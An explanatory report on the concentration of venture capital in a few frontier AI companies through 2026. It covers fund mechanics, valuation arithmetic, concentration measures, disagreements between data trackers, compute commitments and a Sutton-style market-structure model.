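# The concentration of AI venture capital and the growing size of the companies founders promise

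## How venture capital works and what a mega-company is

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares, which they hope to sell later at a large profit. Since the early 2020s, a growing proportion of this money has gone to a handful of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, founders have gone from promising investors a company worth a billion dollars to promising one worth a trillion, and investors have funded them on that basis.

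### From investor to company and back

Most of the money in a venture fund comes from limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds and university endowments. LPs promise a sum at the start and have no say in which companies the fund invests in. The VC firm that manages the fund then collects the money in installments as it finds companies to invest in. At any moment, therefore, venture funds have promised money that they have not yet invested, which the industry calls dry powder.

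A fund usually lasts about ten years. Its managers tend to make their first investments in the early years, hold some money back to buy more shares in the companies that do well, and spend the remaining time waiting for a chance to sell. They earn a yearly fee, typically around 2% of the money investors have promised, and a share of the profit, typically 20%.

A $100 million fund that charges a flat 2% annual fee for ten years collects $20 million, which leaves $80 million to invest in companies (many funds lower the fee in later years). If the shares sell for $300 million, the LPs first get their $100 million back. The managers keep $40 million of the $200 million profit, and the LPs end up with $260 million. If the shares sell for only $90 million, there is no profit to divide, but the managers have still collected $20 million in fees. Fee income grows with the size of the fund, however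 the investments perform. According to *Welcome Back to the Unicorn Club, 10 Years Later*, a review by the US venture firm Cowboy Ventures, venture funds attracted $580 billion in additional capital between 2013 and 2021, which brought more than $11 billion in additional fee income.

A private company raises venture capital in rounds, selling new shares in each one. Seed money pays for a prototype and a first test of demand. A Series A round pays for a larger team and the search for customers, and later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on. *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, shows how much deal sizes differ between stages. FileAI of Singapore raised $14 million in its Series A. Databricks, a US data and AI company, had reached Series K by 2025 and raised $1 billion. Across all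 AI deals that year, the average early-stage deal was about $11.8 million and the average later-stage deal was $131 million.

LPs get no money back until there is an exit, the event that lets investors turn shares into cash. This is usually a stock market listing (an initial public offering, or IPO) or a sale of the whole company. *The Unicorn Puzzle* (Davydova, Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 2023) followed 639 US startups that reached a valuation of $1 billion by September 2021. On average, they took 6.9 years and about five funding rounds to reach that valuation. Those that went on to an exit took roughly three more years, for a total of ten years as private companies, which is about the whole life of a typical fund. Two thirds of the 639 had not exited when the data ended. Of the 202 that had, 137 reached the stock market and 21 failed. Few failed, but the data end at the peak of a long bull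 market, when weak companies could still raise money.

### What a valuation measures

Before a company exits, its post-money valuation serves as a proxy for its worth. This is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares after the round. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, which is the company's value before the investment at the same share price.

The largest round of early 2026 makes a convenient example. On March 31 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had closed a round of $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The rest is arithmetic:

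- Pre-money valuation: $852 billion − $122 billion = $730 billion.
- Share of the company sold: $122 billion ÷ $852 billion = about 14%.

Existing owners hold a smaller percentage after this exchange, but they do not lose money. Someone who held 1% of OpenAI before the round held about 0.86% afterward, and the stake was worth $7.3 billion at the round's price in both cases.

OpenAI could receive at most $122 billion in cash from the round, not the $852 billion at which it was valued. It called the $122 billion "committed capital." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of the $50 billion from Amazon depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round would total $87 billion. At the same share price, the post-money valuation would be $817 billion, and the new investors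 would own a little under 11% of the company.

A limited group of investors negotiated terms for about a seventh of OpenAI, and the formula applies their price to the other six sevenths, which did not change hands. The resulting valuation is therefore not a market price either. On a stock exchange, people who think a company is overpriced can sell their shares or bet against it, which pushes the price down. In a private round, they mostly just stay away, so the investors willing to pay the price set it.

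The formula also treats all shares as equal, which they rarely are in private companies. New investors usually get preferred shares, which carry protections that the common shares of founders and employees lack. The standard example is the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014, raising $150 million. Multiplying $15.46 by all 388 million shares and options gave a valuation of $6 billion, which newspapers reported as Square's worth. But part of the $15.46 paid for guarantees that came with the new shares, which made up only 2.5% of the total. Their buyers would receive at least $15.46 a share if someone bought the company and at least $18.56 a share if it went public, ahead of all other shareholders.

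*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses a model to separate the value of a company's shares from the value of the contractual protections some investors receive with them. It estimates that Square was worth $2.2 billion after its last private round. Square went public in November 2015 at $9 a share, 42% below the price in that round, and the protected investors received extra shares to make up the difference. Across 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, the reported figure was on average 48% higher than the modeled value. Fourteen of the valuations were more than double the modeled value, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion after accounting for the contract terms.

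Generous terms for investors can raise a company's valuation even as the company weakens. In August 2008, after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back. Its post-money valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but under Gornall and Strebulaev's model, its fair value fell 67%.

These are model estimates for companies of the 2010s, so they don't justify simply cutting today's AI valuations by a third. The protections matter most when a company does badly; if it does very well, preferred and common shares pay the same. OpenAI's announcement names the investors in its round but doesn't give the rights attached to their shares, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the calculation for OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

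### From unicorn to mega-company

The industry sorts private companies by valuation, an imperfect number. The best-known label is "unicorn," which means a private, venture-backed company valued at $1 billion or more. Aileen Lee, the founder of Cowboy Ventures, introduced the word in a TechCrunch article in November 2013. In a Stanford talk, available in transcript from the university's entrepreneurship program (STVP, 2024), she recalled that she first used a very long phrase about billion-dollar companies founded in the last ten years and thought of "unicorn" only at the end.

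Lee counted US startups that had become worth $1 billion within ten years, whether or not they were still private, and most of her 39 companies had already gone public or been acquired. "Unicorn" now refers only to private companies, and private companies worth that much hardly existed in the dot-com era. Fortune's *The Age of Unicorns* (2015) pointed out that neither Google nor Amazon was ever worth $1 billion as a private company. When Lee's firm repeated its count in 2023, it found 532 unicorns. The label may have had some influence on valuations. About 21% of the 2023 unicorns were valued at almost exactly $1 billion, compared with 10% in 2013, and Davydova and colleagues note that some founders grant new investors special privileges to reach that valuation.

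As unicorns became common, people in the industry added larger sizes:

- A decacorn is worth more than $10 billion. Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, passed that mark in 2025 with a valuation of $11 billion.
- A hectocorn, or centicorn, is worth more than $100 billion, according to the encyclopedia entry *Unicorn (finance)*. Databricks crossed this line in 2025. Cowboy Ventures uses "superunicorn" for venture-backed companies of the same size, including those already on the stock market.
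- A trillion-dollar startup has no settled name. Garfinkle (2025), in *Can a startup be worth a trillion dollars?*, asked venture investors for one and got "terracap," "gigacorn," "Kaiju-corn" and "triceratops," the last from an investor who added that the triceratops went extinct.

"Mega-company" has no standard definition. Here it means a company worth, or expected to be worth, at least $100 billion. Hectocorns have the same threshold, but "mega-company" also covers public companies and younger ones whose founders and investors are aiming for that size.

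Four such companies come up repeatedly in this report. In March 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and revenue of $2 billion a month. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, merged in 2026 into SpaceX, which Musk also runs. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates driverless taxis in 15 US cities. It was valued at $126 billion in a $16 billion funding round in February (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, while Waymo's AI is built specifically for driving.

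### Claim, price and outcome

When people say that an AI company "is worth" a trillion dollars, they may mean the value its founders say it will reach, the value implied by what investors just paid for a small share of it, or the value it turned out to have. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

When OpenAI announced its March funding round, it wrote that it was "becoming the core infrastructure for AI" and compared the moment to the building of electricity, highways and the internet. The announcement also contains figures that an auditor could check, such as monthly revenue. The comparison with electricity is a claim about the future, which is easy to make, and its audience includes people who might buy shares.

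A price is firmer than a founder's claim because someone has put money behind it, but a high price does not show that the claim is true or that the buyers expect the company to be worth that amount. Suppose investors think a company has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $5 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The average outcome is $1 trillion, so even after discounting for risk and years of waiting, they could reasonably invest at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars while believing that the company will probably fail. Such bets are normal in venture capital, where returns follow a power law and a few investments account for most of the total. A later collapse would not by itself show that the price was foolish.

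A company's valuation can also run far ahead of its present results. Alphabet's division of experimental businesses, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo's $126 billion valuation is about 85 times the entire division's annual revenue at that rate, so its investors are paying almost entirely for taxis that are not yet on the road.

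The outcome is the cash a company eventually delivers to investors at an exit and, over a longer period, the profits it delivers to whoever owns the shares. Most unicorns' outcomes are still unknown. In 2023, Cowboy Ventures found that 93% of the 532 unicorns it studied had a value only on paper. Around 40% were trading below $1 billion in secondary markets, where existing shareholders resell their stakes, based on orders for 290 of them.

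A listing replaces the negotiated price with a market price, which can be much higher or lower. Square's shares came to market well below the price in its last private round. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, and the company was valued about $535 billion higher when it listed in November. The shares closed 17% above the IPO price on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026), but later prices may be very different. In the decade to 2023, at least 20 US unicorns went public and then fell below a $1 billion valuation, more than the 14 public companies on Cowboy Ventures' list that were still above it.

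## How much of the money goes to a few AI companies

Investors put a record total of about $300 billion into private companies worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and more than $180 billion of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo. The total comes from Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding. CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* (2026) reposted Crunchbase's first count, which was $297 billion for roughly 6,000 startups. Other databases give different totals but have the same four companies at the top.

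### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the top-k share, which is the amount the k largest recipients raised divided by the total. If OpenAI's round is counted at its final size of $122 billion, the top four raised $188 billion of the quarter's $300 billion, a share of about 63%.

The top-four share does not depend on how the four companies divide the money. If each had raised $47 billion, the share would still be 63%. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market, accounts for this division. It is the sum of the squared shares of all recipients, so it equals 1 if one company gets everything and is close to 0 if thousands of companies get equal amounts.

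| Company | Raised ($ billion) | Share of $300 billion | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 122 | 40.7% | 0.165 |
| Anthropic | 30 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
| xAI | 20 | 6.7% | 0.004 |
| Waymo | 16 | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| All four (before rounding) | 188 | 62.7% | 0.183 |

The other companies shared the remaining $112 billion. If none of them raised more than Waymo, their squared shares add at most 0.02 to the index. The index for the whole quarter was therefore between 0.18 and about 0.20. A market of n equal companies has an index of 1/n, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is between 4.9 and 5.5.

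OpenAI accounts for nine tenths of the 0.183. Without its round, the other three companies would contribute about 0.05 to the index for the remaining $178 billion, which is equivalent to at most 20 companies with equal shares.

Both measures also depend on the period, because very large rounds come months apart and a single one makes up more of the total over a shorter period. In February 2026, when Crunchbase recorded the OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo rounds, those three companies took 83% of the month's $189 billion (Fortune, 2026). The money was less concentrated over nine months. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives figures from another database company, CB Insights. From January to September, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of the $698.3 billion total. The two companies alone contribute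 0.054 to the index, so the money was at most as spread out as if 18 companies had received equal amounts.

### How the shares have changed

The best long series cover the United States. The ten largest deals accounted for 38.9% of US deal value in the first nine months of 2025, according to *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025), an analysis for the data company PitchBook. Stanford calls this the highest share "by 20%" in a series that starts in 2015, apparently meaning 20 percentage points. Four deals, the largest worth $40 billion, made up $77.5 billion of the $250 billion total. In the fourth quarter, the 11 largest deals accounted for 41% of the value, according to GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026* (2026).

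Concentration then made a much bigger jump. The five largest US deals took 73.2% of the money in the first quarter, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade group. A single quarter exaggerates concentration, but the half-year figure is also high. OpenAI's round, Anthropic's two rounds, and xAI's and Waymo's rounds total about $253 billion, or 61% of US deal value from January to June.

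Stanford compares venture capital with the stock market, where the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 39.7% of the index's value in November 2025. That percentage is similar to the venture figure, but it describes value built up over decades rather than where nine months of new money went. In September 2025, AI companies made up about 36% of the value of all US venture-backed companies, though they were receiving 65% of the new money.

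AI's share of that new money has grown for a decade. The second-quarter edition of the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) gives these yearly amounts for the US, from which the shares follow:

| Year | All US deal value ($ billion) | AI deal value ($ billion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 12.3 | 15% |
| 2017 | 93.7 | 16.1 | 17% |
| 2018 | 149.7 | 29.9 | 20% |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 25% |
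| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 28% |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 34% |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% |
| 2026, first half | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% |

AI's share of venture funding rose every year, including two years when AI companies raised less than the year before. From 2021 to 2023, AI funding fell by 42%, less than the 60% drop in funding for everything else. From 2023 to 2025, AI funding roughly tripled, while other funding grew by about 15%.

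Unlike the earlier rises, the one in 2026 came from larger deals. AI companies' share of the money went from 65% in 2025 to 86% in the first half of 2026, while their share of US deals stayed at about 43%. Megadeals, which are rounds of $100 million or more, took 56% of US deal value in 2024, 67% in 2025 and 87.5% in the first half of 2026.

AI's share of venture capital worldwide rose from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025, according to the OECD brief. CB Insights found that the average deal grew from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, while the median only grew from $3 million to $3.4 million. A few companies pulled the average up, while the typical startup that raised money got slightly more than before.

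### How much depends on a few rounds

The five largest US deals of the first quarter of 2026 made up 73.2% of the quarter's $267.2 billion in deal value. They went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and the data company Databricks, and all other deals came to about $72 billion. GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's round was worth more than all US deals combined in any earlier quarter. The accounting firm KPMG noted in *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) that US funding would have set a record even without that round.

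By a rough comparison, the rest of the market also grew in early 2026, and concentration rose because funding from the largest deals grew much faster. The $72 billion is less than the 2025 average of about $80 billion a quarter, but that average includes giant deals. Without the ten largest, the first nine months of 2025 averaged around $51 billion a quarter.

AI's share of US deal value rose from 65% in 2025 to 86% in the first half of 2026. Without the five rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, the 2026 share drops to 64%. Large rounds also raised the 2025 share, which falls to 54% without the four AI deals of $10 billion or more that closed by September. AI's share therefore grew by about ten percentage points among the smaller rounds, and the giant rounds supplied the rest of the increase.

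### The third quarter of 2026

No company raised close to $65 billion or $122 billion between July and September 2026, so the quarter offers a check on these calculations. Crunchbase counted $159 billion in venture funding, 25% less than in the second quarter. AI companies raised $102 billion of that, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Their share was lower than in either of the two previous quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

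The money was also spread over more companies. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second, and together they took around a third of all funding. A year earlier, only 18 companies had accounted for a third, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from Crunchbase's data. AI's share of funding was therefore higher than in the third quarter of 2025, while the largest companies' share was, if anything, slightly lower.

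CB Insights' figures show that concentration by company fell sharply from the first quarter. The leading fundraisers it listed were OpenAI with $10 billion, Databricks and Safe Superintelligence with $5 billion each, and the data center company Crusoe with $3.9 billion. Those four raised about 13% of the quarter's $187.2 billion, compared with 63% for the top four in Crunchbase's first-quarter figures. If no other company raised more than Crusoe, the Herfindahl index was at most 0.023, equivalent to an even split among more than 40 companies, compared with about five in the first quarter.

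CB Insights also found that AI's share fell, to 55% from roughly 77% in the first half of the year. For the US, NVCA (2026) puts total deal value at $515.8 billion through September, with 82.7% going to AI. The third quarter accounted for $98.4 billion of that total. Subtracting the first-half figures gives AI roughly 70% of the quarter's deal value, but this is approximate because PitchBook has since added several billion dollars to its first-half total. KPMG (2026) counted $170.9 billion worldwide across 8,341 deals and described the large rounds as concentrated in AI and AI infrastructure, but gave no percentage.

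All the available shares therefore fell from the first half, but both Crunchbase's global figure and the rough US figure remained above their 2025 levels. Funding was bound to look less concentrated in a quarter without an OpenAI-sized round, so the drop is weak evidence that investors are losing enthusiasm for AI.

Money that a company raises on the stock market does not count as venture capital, so concentration by company may keep falling even if investors' preferences do not change. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in the second quarter, according to *KPMG 2026 Q2創投報告* (中央社, 2026), a KPMG release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency. That is more than five times what Waymo raised in February, and none of the venture totals include it. Anthropic went public in November, as Combs reported. If these companies keep raising tens of billions of dollars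 from public shareholders, venture statistics will show less concentration even though the same companies are still absorbing the capital.

### Countries and cities

The US took nearly two thirds of global deal value in 2025, its highest share since 2013, according to the NVCA (2026) yearbook. In the first quarter of 2026, the Americas took $270.1 billion of the $330.9 billion that KPMG (2026) counted worldwide, or 82%, and almost all of it went to the US. Four rounds, by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, account for most of this jump. Without them, the US share would have been about 55%. The US share fell back to 64% in the second quarter, when the US received $144.9 billion, Asia $50.8 billion and Europe $25.6 billion.

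Funding is less concentrated in Europe than in the United States. European companies raised $25.7 billion in the first quarter, and KPMG (2026) lists six rounds of $1 billion or more, the largest of which was $2 billion for the data center operator Nscale. Those six rounds made up about a third of the European total, while four companies took 71% of the American total.

Within the US, the money goes mainly to the San Francisco Bay Area. Companies there raised $98.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 68% of the national total, followed by New York City with $11.7 billion. But $65 billion of the Bay Area's money was a single round for Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. Without that round the region's share would have been about 42%, so much of the geographic concentration reflects the concentration of money in a few companies.

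Private funding in China is also concentrated in a few AI companies, on a smaller scale. Three developers of AI models, DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot, took about 30% of all private funding in the country in the first half of 2026, according to IT Juzi, a Chinese database of private companies. DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round was the third largest in the world in the second quarter, and StepFun raised $2.5 billion. Anthropic's round that quarter was almost nine times the size of DeepSeek's. In the US, the top three companies took about 57% of the money over the same half-year, so funding appears less concentrated in China, provided that IT Juzi and PitchBook define private funding in roughly the same way.

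### Why the trackers disagree

The OECD put AI's share of global venture capital in 2025 at 61%. PitchBook put it at 53%, according to the Japanese bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), and CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) put it at 48%. Their totals for all venture capital also differ. CB Insights counted $469 billion, and PitchBook counted $512 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). The gap in AI's share was wider for the first quarter of 2026, when Crunchbase's first count gave AI 81% of the money and the Venture Beacon report, summarized in the law firm Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026), gave it 61%.

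Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. PitchBook defines AI broadly, and a company with its AI label can have other labels too. A table in its second-quarter report lists 15 large US unicorns, and 13 of them have the AI label, including the payments company Stripe and the prediction market Polymarket. Stanford found that companies selling software by subscription took 55% of US deal value at their peak, but only 7% in 2025 once he excluded those that PitchBook also classifies as AI.

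A narrow definition of AI gives a much smaller total. Struta (2025), using data from S&P Global Market Intelligence, counted $73.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025 for generative AI companies, whose products generate text, images or code. That count includes OpenAI and Anthropic. PitchBook's broad label covered around $160 billion in the same months in the US alone. As more ordinary software companies add AI features, the AI share under a broad label will rise even if investors do not change what they buy. The top-k share avoids this problem because OpenAI's $122 billion is the same amount under any label.

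Trackers also differ on what counts as venture capital. One Crunchbase analysis, which CryptoRank reposted, covered only rounds labeled Series A through Series J, so it left out OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025, the largest of that year. CB Insights, by contrast, included a $2.2 billion deal for Liverpool FC, a football club, among the largest European venture deals of the third quarter of 2026. That deal made up 7% of Europe's total for the quarter. Much of the money in the biggest AI rounds comes from large technology corporations, so counting only money from venture funds would lower both the totals and the share going to frontier AI companies.

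AI's measured share of venture funding can depend more on the count of total funding than on the definition of AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $102 billion in AI funding and CB Insights counted $103.3 billion. But AI's share was 64% for Crunchbase and 55% for CB Insights, because CB Insights counted $28 billion more in total funding. Despite their similar AI totals, the two firms also differed on which AI companies raised the most. CB Insights ranked OpenAI first with $10 billion, while Databricks and Safe Superintelligence led Crunchbase's list with $5 billion each.

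A third source of disagreement is when to count money as raised. Investors often pay in installments, called tranches, or include sums they promised earlier. For example, PitchBook and NVCA report that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026, so only $50 billion was new. A tracker that records such a promise when investors make it and later records the full round counts the same dollars twice. Other promised money may never arrive, such as the conditional $35 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI. Leaving that sum out of the first quarter lowers the top-four share from 63% to 58% and the four companies' contribution to the Herfindahl index from 0.18 to 0.13.

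Finally, the numbers change after publication. Crunchbase listed OpenAI's round at $110 billion in its February data and $120 billion by the end of March, before OpenAI announced the final $122 billion. Figures for older periods also change, because trackers learn of some deals late and reclassify others. Crunchbase first estimated AI's share for the third quarter of 2025 at 46% (Chauhan, 2025, *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows*), but its comparison a year later implied 50%. The NVCA (2026) yearbook put AI at 50.9% of US deal value in 2024, while PitchBook's figures from a few months later imply 54%. A change of three or four percentage points between two reports can therefore be due to revision alone.

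These choices change even the most widely repeated statistic of the boom, the share of venture funding that went to OpenAI and Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The two companies announced rounds worth about $217 billion, which is 43% of the $510 billion Crunchbase counted in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) and 39% of the $560.4 billion counted by KPMG (2026). Subtracting Amazon's conditional $35 billion and Anthropic's earlier $15 billion from both the companies' rounds and the totals lowers the share to 36% on Crunchbase's count and 33% on KPMG's.

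## Why frontier AI companies raise so much

OpenAI and Anthropic raise so much money mainly to secure computing power, or compute. They use it for training, which is building a model from enormous quantities of text and other data, and for inference, which is running the finished model whenever someone asks a question or assigns a task. They pay for training even if nobody uses the model, and their inference costs grow as customers use it more.

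### What the money buys

The most detailed public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing and amended in November. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Compute is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

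It is less clear how much of this went to training. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the half-year's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion and its computing and infrastructure costs for research at $9.7 billion. Together these exceed the $8.945 billion compute total, so at least one of them probably includes other costs, such as researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion is all compute, about $6.5 billion remains for training and experiments. That covers the whole research program, including failed runs and small tests, and Anthropic could not have developed any of its models by paying only for the final training run.

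Chips account for most of the cost of new computing capacity. The industry measures data centers by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces the loans behind part of Anthropic's expansion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The chips therefore cost around three times as much per gigawatt as the buildings, although these figures leave out what the developers paid from their own funds.

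Anthropic has announced agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity, and with Google and Broadcom for another five. At the rates in Epoch AI's example, ten gigawatts would cost about $450 billion to build. Anthropic does not have to pay that sum upfront, because other companies own most of the equipment and charge Anthropic to use it.

Staff are the other large expense. Anthropic's employees each cost it more than $100,000 per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). A figure that high probably includes share awards, which dilute existing owners' stakes but use no cash.

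According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Customers' payments covered most of its costs, so investors' money has so far served mainly as a reserve to back contracts for future computing.

### Commitments years ahead of demand

Those contracts are much larger than the reserve. Anthropic's November 10 amendment put its purchase and lease commitments, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

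| Period | Commitments ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 12 months after September 30, 2026 | 70.7 |
| Rest of the period to the end of 2030 | 380.9 |
| Later, almost all from 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 |
| Total | 900.9 |

The $70.7 billion is more than three times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its second-quarter rate. Its $131 billion in cash would cover slightly less than two years at $70.7 billion a year. To pay the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, the company needs far more revenue, more capital or both.

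Some of these commitments depend on conditions or come with a right to terminate. They made up $213.8 billion of the total when it stood at $895.4 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Forlini reported that deals with SpaceX between May and October gave Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's prospectus on the May agreements, under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side could terminate with 90 days' notice.

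Anthropic signs contracts for computing capacity far in advance because data centers take years to build and waiting is expensive. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts.

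In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. This helped turn a second-quarter operating profit into a third-quarter loss (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company with a large cash reserve can credibly promise to pay for years, and therefore gets its compute at a lower price.

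OpenAI's plans are of a similar size, though it has published less about them. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. The later figure may be higher partly because it includes infrastructure. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over those years, which is roughly how much outside money it would need.

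### Why a bigger market need not hold more firms

A larger market usually has room for more firms. If every bakery needs one oven, a town that doubles in size can support more bakeries. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that this reasoning fails when firms can attract customers by spending more on quality or advertising. He called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, "endogenous" because firms choose the amount and "sunk" because they cannot get it back. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, larger markets could be much less concentrated, but where they advertised heavily, a few firms kept a large share even in the largest markets.

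One version of his theory uses the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much to sell and the market sets the price. Suppose buyers spend a total of S dollars and care only about quality per dollar, so a product twice as good sells for twice the price. Each firm decides whether to enter the market, chooses its quality u and pays Fuᵇ to reach it, then decides how much to sell. F is the cost of reaching quality 1, and b determines how steeply that cost rises with quality. Producing one more unit costs the same at every quality.

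1. A firm that sells more pushes the price down. It does best when its margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its share of the market's revenue. With N identical firms, each takes in S/N and keeps 1/N of that after production costs, so it earns S/N² before paying for quality.
2. If one firm raises its quality by 1% and the others do nothing, it gains market share. By step 1, price × (1 − share) equals the production cost per unit, which is the same for everyone, and price is proportional to quality. So u × (1 − share) must also be the same for every firm. Solving for the share shows that the firm gains ((N − 1)/N)² of a percentage point. Its earnings are S × share², so they rise by 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³.
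3. The 1% improvement costs the firm 1% of bFuᵇ. Firms keep improving until the gain equals the cost: 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = bFuᵇ.
4. New firms enter until there is no profit left: S/N² = Fuᵇ.
5. Dividing the equation in step 3 by the one in step 4 gives 2(N − 1)²/N = b, which is the same as N + 1/N − 2 = b/2.

Market size (S) and F have both dropped out. When the market grows, each firm gains more from being better than its rivals, so all of them spend more on quality, and the extra spending uses up the profit that would have attracted new firms.

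With b = 3, doubling quality costs eight times as much. The formula becomes N + 1/N = 3.5, and N is about 3.2. Real markets hold whole firms, so here are the results for three and four firms in a market of $100 billion a year:

| Firms | Revenue each ($ billion) | Earnings before quality costs | Spending on quality | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 9.4 | −3.1 |

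Three firms make a small profit, but if a fourth entered, they would all lose money. In a $1 trillion market, every dollar figure in the table is ten times larger, and there is still room for only three firms. If each firm instead paid a fixed $1 billion and could not buy more quality, the equation in step 4 alone would determine the number of firms, which would be ten in a $100 billion market and 31 in a $1 trillion market.

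Nobody has measured b well for AI, but the number of firms does not change much across plausible values. If making a model worth twice as much to buyers takes ten times the spending, b is about 3.3 and the market holds 3.4 firms. If it takes a hundred times the spending, b is about 6.6 and the market holds 5.1 firms.

### How well the model fits AI

Training resembles the kind of spending Sutton had in mind. A company trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers, so the same improvement is worth more to a company in a larger market. *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing its own business this way, as a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, better products and more revenue, which pays for more compute.

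Buyers also respond to quality, as the model requires. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, much more slowly than earlier in the year. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to customers disliking several Claude models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

Other assumptions fit less well. Sutton's version assumes that quality does not affect production costs, whereas a more capable AI model often costs more to run because it is larger or works longer on each answer. Much of the $900.9 billion will also pay for serving customers. That spending rises with sales, so it does not limit the number of firms the way training costs do.

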